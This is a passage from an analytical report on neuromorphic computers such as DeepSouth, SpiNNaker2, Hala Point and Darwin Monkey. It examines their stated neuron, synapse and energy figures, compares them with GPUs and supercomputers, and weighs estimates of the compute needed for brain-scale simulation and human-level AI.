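The university describes the rate as "rivalling the estimated rate of operations in the human brain", without citing an estimate. The same announcement also puts the brain at an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ mathematical operations per second, which is about 4,400 times DeepSouth's rate. Both statements could be true if each synaptic operation were equivalent to about 4,400 mathematical operations, but Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 per spike.

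DeepSouth's 228 trillion per second is better compared with Carlsmith's count of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, and it falls within that range. It would be enough for 2.3 spikes per second at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or one spike about every four seconds at each of 10¹⁵.

A machine that reaches the right rate still can't simulate a brain unless it can also store the connections or regenerate them as it runs. In *An FPGA-based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator*, Wang, Thakur and van Schaik (2018) grouped their simulated neurons into clusters modelled on columns in the cortex, because a large network would otherwise have needed too much memory. André van Schaik now directs the centre that is building DeepSouth, though the announcement doesn't mention whether the new machine uses the same design.

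Results from a single FPGA suggest how ambitious DeepSouth's target of 228 trillion synaptic events per second is. In *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, Lindqvist and Podobas (2024) simulated a standard model of a small patch of cortex 25% faster than real time, with the chip's own memory as the bottleneck. Their simulators used just under 21 billionths of a joule per synaptic event, less than any earlier published result for that model. At that energy per event, DeepSouth's target would take about 4.8 megawatts. DeepSouth's design may be far more efficient, but the university promises "far less power" than other supercomputers need without giving a figure in watts.

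The university aimed to have DeepSouth operating by April 2024. There appears to be no published report since then of the machine running a brain-scale network or of a measured rate of 228 trillion, so the figure is best treated as a design target for now.

### SpiNNaker2 machines

The builders of SpiNNaker2 machines have been more open about where their numbers come from. Each chip has 152 ARM cores, each with 128 kilobytes of its own memory. A board holds 48 chips, and a rack holds 90 boards. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced that the university's machine, SpiNNcloud, was going into operation with 35,000 chips and over five million cores.

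Hector Gonzalez, co-founder of the company that sells these machines, explained SpiNNcloud's neuron count in eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. He multiplied five million cores by 1,000 neurons per core to get 5 billion neurons, about 6% of the number in a human brain. The 1,000 is an assumption about how much work one core can do in each millisecond. With a more complicated neuron model or more connections, a core could handle fewer neurons. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) puts the capacity of the first SpiNNaker machine at roughly a billion neurons and a trillion synapses, also depending on the neuron model.

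A table in TU Dresden (2024) gives a higher figure of 10 billion neurons for a machine with five million cores. That figure probably comes from an earlier plan, since SPRIND's *Artificial intelligence, inspired by nature* describes a SpiNNcloud with 70,000 chips in 16 racks, twice what the university built. *Deployment of the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, a project page, says the machine will have "the capacity to simulate the human brain in real-time", but neither 5 nor 10 billion neurons would be enough for that.

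The 2024 table also lists "10 bill. synapses", or one per neuron. This may be a mistranslation of the German "Billion", which means trillion. Ten trillion synapses would give each neuron 1,000 and would fit in the 43 terabytes of memory that the table lists, at about four bytes each.

SpiNNaker2 is also rated in ordinary operations. heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* attributes up to 0.3 quintillion operations per second, or 300 petaops, to a single rack of 656,640 cores. That would be about 457 billion per core, far too many for such a small processor. The company's announcement, which TechPowerUp (2024) reproduced, uses the term "pre-exascale" after describing a multi-rack system with at least 10 billion neurons. If the 300 petaops figure is for that system, which has 10.5 million cores, each core performs about 29 billion operations per second,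 and Dresden's half-size machine would be rated at about 150 petaops.

Even 29 billion is too fast for the ARM cores alone. Gonzalez and colleagues write that each core also has circuits for multiplying matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit integers. These circuits probably account for most of the rating. If so, the figure mostly measures ordinary deep-network arithmetic and is a poor guide to how many spikes the machine can process.

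The demonstrations that Gonzalez and colleagues report ran on single chips and were much smaller than these capacities. The team described larger applications as planned. One network recognised hand gestures using 128 cores. Another, on a prototype chip, learned to recognise handwritten digits with 410 neurons. Shortly after the full machine's launch, Vogginger (2025) wrote in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* that it "will allow" real-time simulations of up to 5 billion neurons, which is a statement about capacity. More recently, *CSR to SNN Pipelines for Neuro-Inspired Platforms* (2026), an ISC conference poster, presents a program for solving large systems of equations and makes no claim about brain-scale simulation.

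Readers of announcements can easily mistake the number of neurons a machine could simulate for the number it has simulated. SpiNNcloud (2025), the company that shares its name with the Dresden machine, described a smaller system at Sandia as "simulating between 150 and 180 million neurons". *'Brain-inspired' supercomputer with no GPUs or storage switched on*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the system has 175,000 cores. At 1,000 neurons per core, that makes 175 million neurons, so the company's range seems to come from the same multiplication rather than from a simulation.

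The company renamed itself Sparxity in 2026 and installed another machine, JUBIS, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. JUBIS has 656,640 cores (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*), about an eighth as many as the Dresden machine. No neuromorphic computer larger than the Dresden machine seems to have appeared in 2026, and in June TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) still called SpiNNcloud the world's largest supercomputer that works like the human brain.

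### Darwin Monkey and the comparison by connections

China's Darwin Monkey has also been presented as the world's largest brain-inspired computer. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab built it from 960 of their own Darwin III chips. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) reports that it has more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts, and compares its scale to a macaque's brain. It has more neurons than Hala Point but fewer than SpiNNcloud, which started operating a few months earlier.

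| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Stated rate | Power | What its builders report running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 380 trillion synapses per second; 20 petaops, apparently dense-equivalent | 2,600 W maximum | A test network of 30 million neurons, on random noise |
| DeepSouth | Not stated | Not stated | 228 trillion synaptic operations per second | Not stated | No run found |
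| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | 5 billion, at 1,000 per core | Possibly 10 trillion | Perhaps 150 petaops, probably matrix arithmetic | Not stated | Single-chip demonstrations of SpiNNaker2 |
| JUBIS, Jülich | About 660 million, at 1,000 per core | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No brain simulation found |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | Not stated | About 2,000 W | Capacity figures only |

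Ranking machines by neuron count hides large differences in the number of synapses per neuron. Darwin Monkey has about 50 and Hala Point about 110, whereas the brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000. The first SpiNNaker, which has been running in Manchester since 2018, has about 1,000.

These differences matter because each spike causes as many synaptic operations as the neuron has connections. If every synapse received one spike per second, a full network running in real time would perform about 100 billion synaptic operations per second on Darwin Monkey, about 128 billion on Hala Point, and about 1 trillion on the first SpiNNaker, even though SpiNNaker has fewer neurons than the other two. A human brain with the same firing rate would perform 100 to 1,000 trillion. Hala Point's circuits can reach that range only by using each of the machine's 128 billion synapses about 800 times per second or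 more, which is a different task from simulating the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ separate connections.

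## Does a brain-sized network need less computing on neuromorphic hardware?

A brain-sized spiking network takes far less arithmetic on a neuromorphic chip than on a GPU that multiplies whole matrices, because the chip skips synapses that aren't carrying spikes. But software can make an ordinary processor skip them too, which eliminates most of the chip's advantage in arithmetic. The remaining differences are in how efficiently each machine stores connections and how fast it delivers spikes.

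### An argument about a gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. He defines "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that someone has already found the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it.

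Byrnes prefers the lower part of Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second. He assigns one FLOP to each, while Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100. Byrnes's figures give at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³.

A commenter on the post objected that a GPU reaches such speeds only on dense matrices. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, but within a patch of cortex no more than a tenth of the possible connections exist. A dense matrix needs an entry for every possible connection, so it would have 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, and the GPU must process all of them at every time step. At 100 steps per second, that is 10¹⁷ operations per second, or twice as many if a multiply-accumulate counts as two.

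The commenter's figure is 1,000 times as large as Byrnes's. Missing connections account for a factor of 10. Silent synapses account for the remaining factor of 100, because a synapse that receives one spike per second is idle in 99 of every 100 steps.

Both factors depend on how the programmer sets up the simulation. The factor of 10 assumes that software can divide the brain into small, fairly dense blocks. Without them, a single matrix for all 86 billion neurons would have about 7 × 10²¹ entries. The factor of 100 depends on the time step. Neuroscientists often use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 per second, which raises the dense count to 10¹⁹.

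The commenter also argued that memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, limits a GPU running a single copy of a network. At one byte per synaptic event, 10¹⁴ events per second require 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes per second, so the network would need 100 cards.

This estimate is much more favorable to GPUs than the 10¹⁷ figure because it assumes that the cards fetch only the synapses that have just received a spike. If they had to read all 10¹⁴ synapses 100 times per second, the job would take 10,000 cards. One byte per synapse is also optimistic, since a sparse network must record where each connection leads as well as its weight. The simulator described in *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) uses eight bytes per synapse, half for the weight and half mainly for the target and the delay. Using eight bytes instead of one would raise the estimate from 100 cards to 800.

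Memory capacity is a tighter limit than bandwidth. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses fill 100 terabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 cards could hold only 2.4% of the synapses, and holding them all would take about 4,200 cards. Those 4,200 cards could read 42 times as many bytes per second as the commenter's estimate requires. Another commenter, a computer engineer, similarly estimated that 17 data-centre GPUs would be enough for the arithmetic, but that holding the weights would take about 960.

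### Does an AI have to copy the brain?

Byrnes answers that an AI doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly or, with vastly more work, simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He also cites one programmer's attempt at a perfect imitation of a 1990 Super Nintendo games console, which strained a 3-gigahertz PC although the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that using the brain's principles directly would take perhaps 100 times less computing than simulating its neurons, but he admits he has no justification for that number.

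Byrnes makes a similar argument about memory. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which he thinks would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He guesses that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much as a person does on the subjects it covers, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. An RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times per second. In a later update, Byrnes considers a figure of 100 gigabytes and says it would change little, though that much would no longer fit on one card.

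The brain might use so many synapses for so little information because it has to store the same thing many times. For instance, each small area of the visual cortex probably learns on its own to detect edges, while a computer program can store one edge detector and apply it to every part of an image.

The first commenter replied that the amount of information has little to do with the size of an efficient circuit. Only a small part of a large sparse network is active at any moment, whereas a compressed network uses all its weights every time. Compression would then save memory but require more arithmetic.

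Byrnes checks this against GPT-3. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through the model takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the brain's language areas do a tenth of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, they use 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought, ten times as much as GPT-3. The commenter estimated 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes them roughly equal. Neither calculation suggests that the brain's sparse layout saves much arithmetic, but both depend on the guess that one pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

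The commenter's figures apply to AI only if a human-level system needs about as many connections as a brain and programmers can't rearrange those connections into a form that suits GPUs. Byrnes is right only if someone discovers how the brain's algorithms work and those algorithms fit into tens of gigabytes. Nobody has established either set of conditions. The commenter's arithmetic is a reasonable guide to the computing needed to copy the brain's network on dense hardware, but it doesn't measure what a different program would need.

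### How many FLOP is a synaptic operation worth?

The exchange rate between synaptic operations and FLOP depends on what the ordinary computer does in place of each synaptic operation. The table assumes 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike per second:

| What the ordinary computer does | FLOP per synaptic operation | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a different program based on the brain's principles (Byrnes's guess) | 0.01 | 10¹² |
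| Adds one weight per spike | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Models each synapse in more detail (Carlsmith's upper figure) | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Multiplies dense blocks 100 times per second | 1,000 | 10¹⁷ |
| Multiplies dense blocks 10,000 times per second | 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |

The rates differ by a factor of ten million, or 100,000 if the computer has to simulate the same network. The dense rates would be ten times higher if each synapse received a spike only once every ten seconds, because dense hardware does the same work whether or not spikes arrive.

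Learning could also require more computing. The researcher known as davidad argued in reply to Byrnes that each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, because learning may depend on around ten interacting variables in each part of a neuron, changing about 100 times per second. That also gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, but for a reason unrelated to dense matrices. A neuromorphic chip would have to do this extra work too, so its count of synaptic operations would understate the computing needed.

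### A brain's worth of Hala Points

Like the graphics cards, Hala Point is limited by storage more than by speed. Each machine holds 128 billion synapses, so a network with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 780 of them. At up to 2,600 watts each, they would draw up to 2 megawatts. Together they could perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ synaptic operations per second, which is 3,000 times what the network needs at one spike per synapse per second.

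Intel's synapse rate may be optimistic, but a lower rate would make little difference. *SpikeBill* (2026), a tool for estimating the resources that spiking networks use, assumes that a Loihi 2 core takes 0.76 to 3.8 billionths of a second per synaptic event. Hala Point's 140,544 cores would then process 37 to 185 trillion events per second, compared with Intel's 380 trillion. Even at the lowest rate, 780 of these machines would be almost 300 times faster than necessary.

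The storage estimate is less reliable because Hala Point can hold only about 18 billion synapses if each has its own 8-bit weight. At that density, a brain-sized network would need about 5,600 machines and up to 14 megawatts. The same weights could fit on 4,200 RTX 4090 cards, which would draw up to 1.9 megawatts at Nvidia's rating of 450 watts each, not counting the computers around them.

These are maximum figures, and a network that is mostly silent would use less power. *SpikeBill* scales figures for the first Loihi chip to estimate that a synaptic event uses 23 trillionths of a joule and a neuron update 33 trillionths. For a whole brain, 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second would use about 2.3 kilowatts, and updating 86 billion neurons every millisecond would use another 2.9 kilowatts. Idle chips and messages between cores would add to that total.

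Spare speed can't easily make up for missing storage. A few machines could in principle simulate the brain one part at a time, swapping parts in and out, but moving 100 terabytes at every millisecond step would require 10¹⁷ bytes per second, equal to the combined memory bandwidth of 100,000 RTX 4090s.

BrainScaleS uses analog circuits that imitate neurons directly. According to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026), one wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biology but has only about 44 million synapses. A brain-sized network would need more than two million wafers. Even a network that seems small enough to fit on the hardware may lose some connections, because the software can't always find a free circuit for each one.

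Results from a much smaller network are consistent with this. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 used substantially less energy than NEURON, a conventional simulator, on models of a worm's nervous system. It also suggests that in larger networks, storing and routing the connections may limit a simulation more than the number of neurons does.

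### One network on many machines

The best evidence on whether neuromorphic hardware saves time or energy comes from a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 0.3 billion synapses, and is usually simulated in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Kurth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* that many teams use this microcircuit because it is the smallest network in which neurons can have both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of being connected to each other.

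In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) compare 14 runs of the model. They measure speed by the real-time factor, the running time divided by the length of the simulated activity. A factor of 0.5 means that a second of activity takes half a second to simulate. They measure efficiency as energy per synaptic event, counting all the energy the machine draws during the simulation. The model produces about 960 million synaptic events per second of simulated activity.

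For example, Kauth and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, ran the model on 35 FPGA boards that drew 929 watts in total. Each simulated second took 0.05 seconds to run (a real-time factor of 0.05), so it used 46 joules. Dividing by 960 million events gives 48 nanojoules (nJ, billionths of a joule) per event.

The table adds results from Lindqvist and Podobas and from Al Hafiz and Podobas to those that Senk and colleagues collected. The last column shows the power that a machine would need for 10¹⁴ events per second if each event cost the same as in the microcircuit:

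| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per event | Power at 10¹⁴ events/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4,400 nJ | 440 MW |
| 2018 | Cluster of three CPU servers | 4.6 | 5,800 nJ | 580 MW |
| 2018 | One Tesla V100 GPU | 1.8 | 470 nJ | 47 MW |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, improved software | 1.0 | 600 nJ | 60 MW |
| 2021 | One CPU server | 0.67 | 330 nJ | 33 MW |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 74 nJ | 7.4 MW |
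| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 nJ | 4.8 MW |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 0.79 | 21 nJ | 2.1 MW |
| 2026 | Two FPGAs | 0.83 | 73 nJ | 7.3 MW |

Published energy figures for the same run sometimes disagree. Senk and colleagues list 284 nJ per event for IBM's INC-3000, a large FPGA cluster that reached a real-time factor of 0.25, but Al Hafiz and Podobas list 783 nJ.

In 2018 neuromorphic hardware had no advantage on this model. Van Albada and colleagues' *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reported 5,900 nJ per synaptic event for the SpiNNaker run, somewhat higher than the figure in the table and almost the same as for the CPU cluster. Earlier tests of simpler networks on SpiNNaker boards had measured 20 nJ. Energy per synaptic event on the same chip can therefore vary by a factor of about 300, depending on the network and the software.

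Later that year, Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, ran the model on a single GPU for less than a tenth of the energy. They blamed SpiNNaker's poor result on a setup that placed only 80 neurons on each core and ran 20 times slower than real time, and they expected better software to help a lot. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes et al., 2019) reports that better software did let SpiNNaker reach real time with the same type of chip, at about 600 nJ per event.

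SpiNNaker's chips are also much older than the GPUs. They are made with a 130-nanometre process, compared with 5 for the RTX 4090, and smaller transistors use less energy. Senk and colleagues argue that, after accounting for this difference, SpiNNaker's design is better than that of CPUs and GPUs. They expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as efficient as its predecessor. It would then use about 60 nJ, only slightly less than the RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022. They list no full-size runs on SpiNNaker2 or Loihi 2.

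The FPGA results are stronger evidence for specialised hardware, because these teams configured the chips for spiking networks. The most efficient FPGA used less than a third of the RTX 4090's energy per event, and the 35-board system ran about five times faster than the card. These gains are useful but far smaller than the factor of 1,000 between sparse and dense counts. The simulators on CPUs and GPUs also look up a neuron's connections when it fires, much as a neuromorphic chip does, instead of computing dense matrices.

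At its measured real-time factor of 0.27, the RTX 4090 processes about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second. Its peak is 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so it has about 24,000 FLOP of capacity for each event, most of which goes unused. The program must also update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, which adds 770 million updates to the 960 million synaptic events. It must also start four GPU jobs at each time step, which takes roughly 10 of the step's 27 microseconds. A bigger network would spread that fixed delay over more events. If the rate per card stayed the same, processing 10¹⁴ events per second would take about 28,000 cards, far more than the 4,200 needed for storage. Storage sets the number of cards needed only if software can deliver spikes much faster than this.

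When a network is spread over several machines, sending spikes between them takes extra time and energy. When Al Hafiz and Podobas moved a half-size microcircuit from one FPGA to two, it ran only 1.4 times faster, and the energy per event rose from 49 to 84 nJ. Moving it from one CPU server to two made it 1.2 times faster and raised the energy per event from 275 to 428 nJ. The power figures in the table are therefore probably too low for a real brain-sized machine.

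Specialised hardware may have its clearest advantage in running small networks much faster than real time. To run the microcircuit 100 times faster than biology, a machine must finish each 0.1-millisecond step in a millionth of a second, and the links between ordinary servers can take at least half that time to deliver a message. Senk and colleagues think FPGA-style designs could plausibly reach this speed. That speed would let neuroscientists study learning that unfolds over hours, but it wouldn't reduce the memory needed to simulate a whole brain.

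The brain uses an estimated 19 to 760 millionths of a nanojoule per synaptic event. Even the most efficient machine in the table uses at least 27,000 times as much.

### Whole brains on ordinary supercomputers

The largest brain simulations have run on conventional supercomputers. Fudan University's 2024 model had 47.8 trillion synapses, but Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, note that it didn't store information about each synapse. They say that NEST, a widely used simulator that does store this information, has run test networks of up to a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses.

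Golosio and colleagues estimate that their GPU version of NEST could simulate 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The largest simulation they report had about 2.6 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU had 64 gigabytes of memory for 2.5 billion synapses, or about 25 bytes per synapse, which is about 25 times the one byte used in the earlier calculations.

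In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) at Sun Yat-sen University ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. Delivering spikes involves little arithmetic and many scattered memory accesses, and the messages between processors averaged 357 bytes, far too short to use the network links efficiently.

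The sustained rate of 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is within Carlsmith's range, but it doesn't measure how much computing the brain needs. Feng and colleagues don't give the ratio of running time to simulated time, so their figure can't be converted into FLOP per second of simulated brain activity. The rate also depends on how detailed the simulated neurons are. A 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer had only 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but its neurons were much more detailed. It ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly 3,000 times as many FLOP/s per neuron as the human-sized model.

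Feng and colleagues kept their model manageable by leaving out much of what a brain does. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, and the synapse strengths are fixed, so the network can't learn. The strengths of connections between regions are based roughly on brain scans, but the links between individual neurons are random. The simulator can save memory by regenerating a neuron's links from a stored seed each time it fires. In a test simulating part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only for fixed synapses, because a random seed can't reproduce the changes made by learning. The team used the model to compare spike patterns in normal and epileptic brains at rest, and gave it no task.

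## Do neuromorphic chips run today's AI models on less energy?

Neuromorphic chips have used less energy than ordinary processors on some small networks that handle one input at a time. There is much less evidence that they do so for large language models, and the results depend heavily on how the GPU used for comparison was set up. Many of the largest savings reported in research papers were calculated for networks that nobody ran on a neuromorphic chip.

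### The usual estimate

Most of these calculations need only a count of operations and two constants. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) on 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 4.6 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), and an addition takes 0.9 pJ. The engineer Mark Horowitz published the underlying figures in 2014 for chips made with a 45-nanometre process, which was already old at the time. An ordinary network performs a MAC for every connection. A spiking network performs an addition, and only when a spike arrives, but it usually runs for several time steps:

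```
ordinary network:  MACs × 4.6 pJ
spiking network:   MACs × time steps × firing rate × 0.9 pJ
```

If a tenth of the neurons fire at each step, a spiking network uses 51 times less energy than the ordinary network when it needs one step, and 13 times less when it needs four.

Zhang and Nurmikko (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction*, used this method to estimate a 70-fold saving. They projected images onto pieces of mouse retina, recorded the spikes of up to 1,836 cells, and trained a spiking network to reconstruct the images from the spikes. The network has between 5 and 6 million weights. For a two-second clip of a moving handwritten digit, the calculation goes like this:

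| | Operations per clip | Energy per operation | Energy per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, computing every connection | 68 billion MACs | 4.6 pJ | 313 mJ |
| Spiking network | 5 billion additions | 0.9 pJ | 4.5 mJ |
| Ratio | 13.6 | 5.1 | About 70 |

The average firing rate was 14.2%, which alone would cut operations sevenfold. The reduction was larger because the layers with the most connections fired less than average. When Zhang and Nurmikko trained another version with a penalty for firing, synaptic operations fell by 21% and the estimated saving rose to 88-fold, although the average firing rate stayed the same. The reconstructions got worse, and their similarity score fell from 0.80 to 0.73.

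The 70-fold saving depends on a weak baseline, a dense version of the same network that computes every connection, apparently at each of the clip's 200 time steps. Nobody trained this version as an ordinary network, and an ordinary network might not need 200 passes to reconstruct one digit. If it needed 20 passes of the same size, it would use 6.8 billion MACs, and the saving would fall to 7-fold.

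Numerical precision affects the saving as much. *Bridging Quantized Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Hardware* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.23 pJ for an 8-bit integer MAC and 0.03 pJ for an 8-bit integer addition, from the same 45-nanometre source. An 8-bit MAC therefore takes about a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit addition. If only the dense version of the retina network used 8-bit numbers, it would need 16 mJ per clip and the saving would be 3.5-fold. If both versions used them, the saving would be about 100-fold.

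### What the constants leave out

The 0.9 pJ figure covers only an adder. Intel's published figure for the first Loihi chip is 23.6 pJ per synaptic operation (quoted in Tang, 2026, *NEXUS*). That is 26 times as much, even though Loihi has smaller transistors than a 45-nanometre chip.

The two figures cover different work, because Loihi's also includes finding the connection, reading its weight from memory and storing the new total. The addition is a small part of that work. Reading memory can use more energy than arithmetic. Reading one 8-bit weight takes 25 pJ at 3.12 pJ per bit, a published figure for a 16-megabyte cache. Each read should use less energy on Loihi, because its memories are much smaller and closer to the circuits that use them.

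A brain performs roughly 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. That rate would take 2,360 watts at 23.6 pJ per operation, in line with the earlier estimate for synaptic events alone, or 90 watts at 0.9 pJ.

At Loihi's energy per operation, the retina network's 5 billion operations would take 118 mJ per clip instead of 4.5 mJ. Comparing 118 mJ with the dense network's 313 mJ would also be unfair, because the dense figure excludes the energy used for memory access. Zhang and Nurmikko acknowledge that moving data can use most of the energy, and they describe the 14-fold reduction in operations as the more robust part of their result.

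An energy estimate based on Loihi's own figure of 23.6 pJ per operation can still be unsound. In *NEXUS*, Tang builds floating-point arithmetic out of spiking neurons that act as logic gates, so that a spiking network gives practically the same answers as the original. *NEXUS* estimates that one block of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would use 724 nanojoules per token (a word or part of a word), and that a GPU would use 58 times as much. But 724 nanojoules covers only about 31,000 operations, while a standard block of that size has about 790,000 weights. Each weight needs a multiplication, and each multiplication needs a circuit of many neurons. Even one operation per weight would take about 19 microjoules, which would cut the saving from 58-fold to roughly twofold. The estimate therefore seems to leave out most of the computation.

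### When the estimate includes memory

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, added memory access to the usual formula and compared three versions of a transformer with about 30 million weights. One uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Another is quantized, meaning that it uses small integers instead. The third is spiking. These results come from a model of energy use, not from measurements on a chip:

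| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Quantized | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking version needs the least energy for arithmetic but slightly more than the quantized version overall, because its neurons have to store their running totals from one time step to the next. Shen and colleagues assume that each total takes 32 bits, and the memory figures imply four time steps, or 128 bits per neuron. The quantized version stores each neuron's output once, apparently in 4 bits.

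The model also accounts for a form of sparsity in the quantized network. Some processors can multiply by an integer one bit at a time, adding the weight for each 1 and skipping each 0, much as a spiking network skips work for neurons that don't fire. Papers that count a full MAC for every connection in a quantized network leave out this possible saving.

The 4% difference between the spiking and quantized versions is too small to show which uses less energy. If the running totals took 16 bits instead of 32, the spiking version would need 14.4 mJ, 13% less than the quantized version. The formulas also count memory access for the neurons' values but not for the weights, which could change all three totals. The finding that quantization alone saves about as much energy as spikes do is more reliable. Both versions use roughly two-fifths of the energy of the 32-bit network, so comparing a spiking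 network only with a 32-bit one attributes to spikes a saving that rounding the numbers would also provide.

Shen and colleagues also found that spiking transformers for images make little use of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates different parts of its input. When they froze some of the attention weights at random values in three spiking models, accuracy on a standard set of small images changed by less than 0.6 percentage points, while an ordinary vision transformer lost 2.4 points. Reducing the spiking models' initial convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, from four to one lowered their accuracy by 6 to 18 points. Language models rely heavily on attention, so energy estimates for these image networks may not apply to them.

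### Measurements on small networks

Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, estimated and measured the energy use of a lip-reading network with 1.5 million weights. They ran the network on the AKD1000, a commercial neuromorphic chip from the Australian company BrainChip, attached to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. By counting operations at a firing rate of 27.6%, they estimated a 13-fold energy saving over an ordinary network of the same design.

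The measured saving was 4.9-fold. For five minutes at a time, a power meter recorded the whole computer's consumption while it ran the same converted network on either the chip or its own processor. The team subtracted the computer's idle power, which both set-ups use anyway. The last column below adds it back:

| Network | Hardware | Inferences per second | Energy per inference above idle | Total energy per inference |
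|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | AKD1000 | 14.6 | 59 mJ | 381 mJ |
| Video only | Raspberry Pi processor | 15.6 | 292 mJ | 593 mJ |
| Video and audio | AKD1000 | 2.6 | 322 mJ | 2,115 mJ |
| Video and audio | Raspberry Pi processor | 13.4 | 312 mJ | 662 mJ |

The video network's saving shrinks to 1.6-fold when idle power is included. The operation count also underestimated absolute energy use, giving 0.3 mJ per sentence when a single inference took 59 mJ above idle, almost 200 times as much.

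The larger network, which also processes sound, saved no energy. It didn't fit on the chip all at once, so the computer had to load it in 22 parts for every inference, compared with 5 for the video network. Delimpasis and colleagues traced much of the problem to BrainChip's software. One part has the same structure in both networks, but the software split it into nine pieces in the larger one because the trained weights were different. Removing small weights might fix this.

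*NAVIR* also reports that the chip used over 100 times less energy than a laptop GPU on the video network. This is weak evidence about GPUs, because the GPU ran only 2.5 inferences per second, a sixth of the Raspberry Pi's speed. With such a small network, most of the GPU's running time was probably software overhead. The GPU also ran the original floating-point network instead of the quantized one.

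The chip's limits also reduce accuracy. It can't run attention, networks with feedback loops or three-dimensional convolutions, which the best lip-reading systems use. On speakers absent from its training data, the quantized video network got 35.3% of words wrong, compared with 10% to 11% for leading conventional systems. Those systems need 5 to 38 times as many operations, so part of the chip's low energy use comes from running a simpler network.

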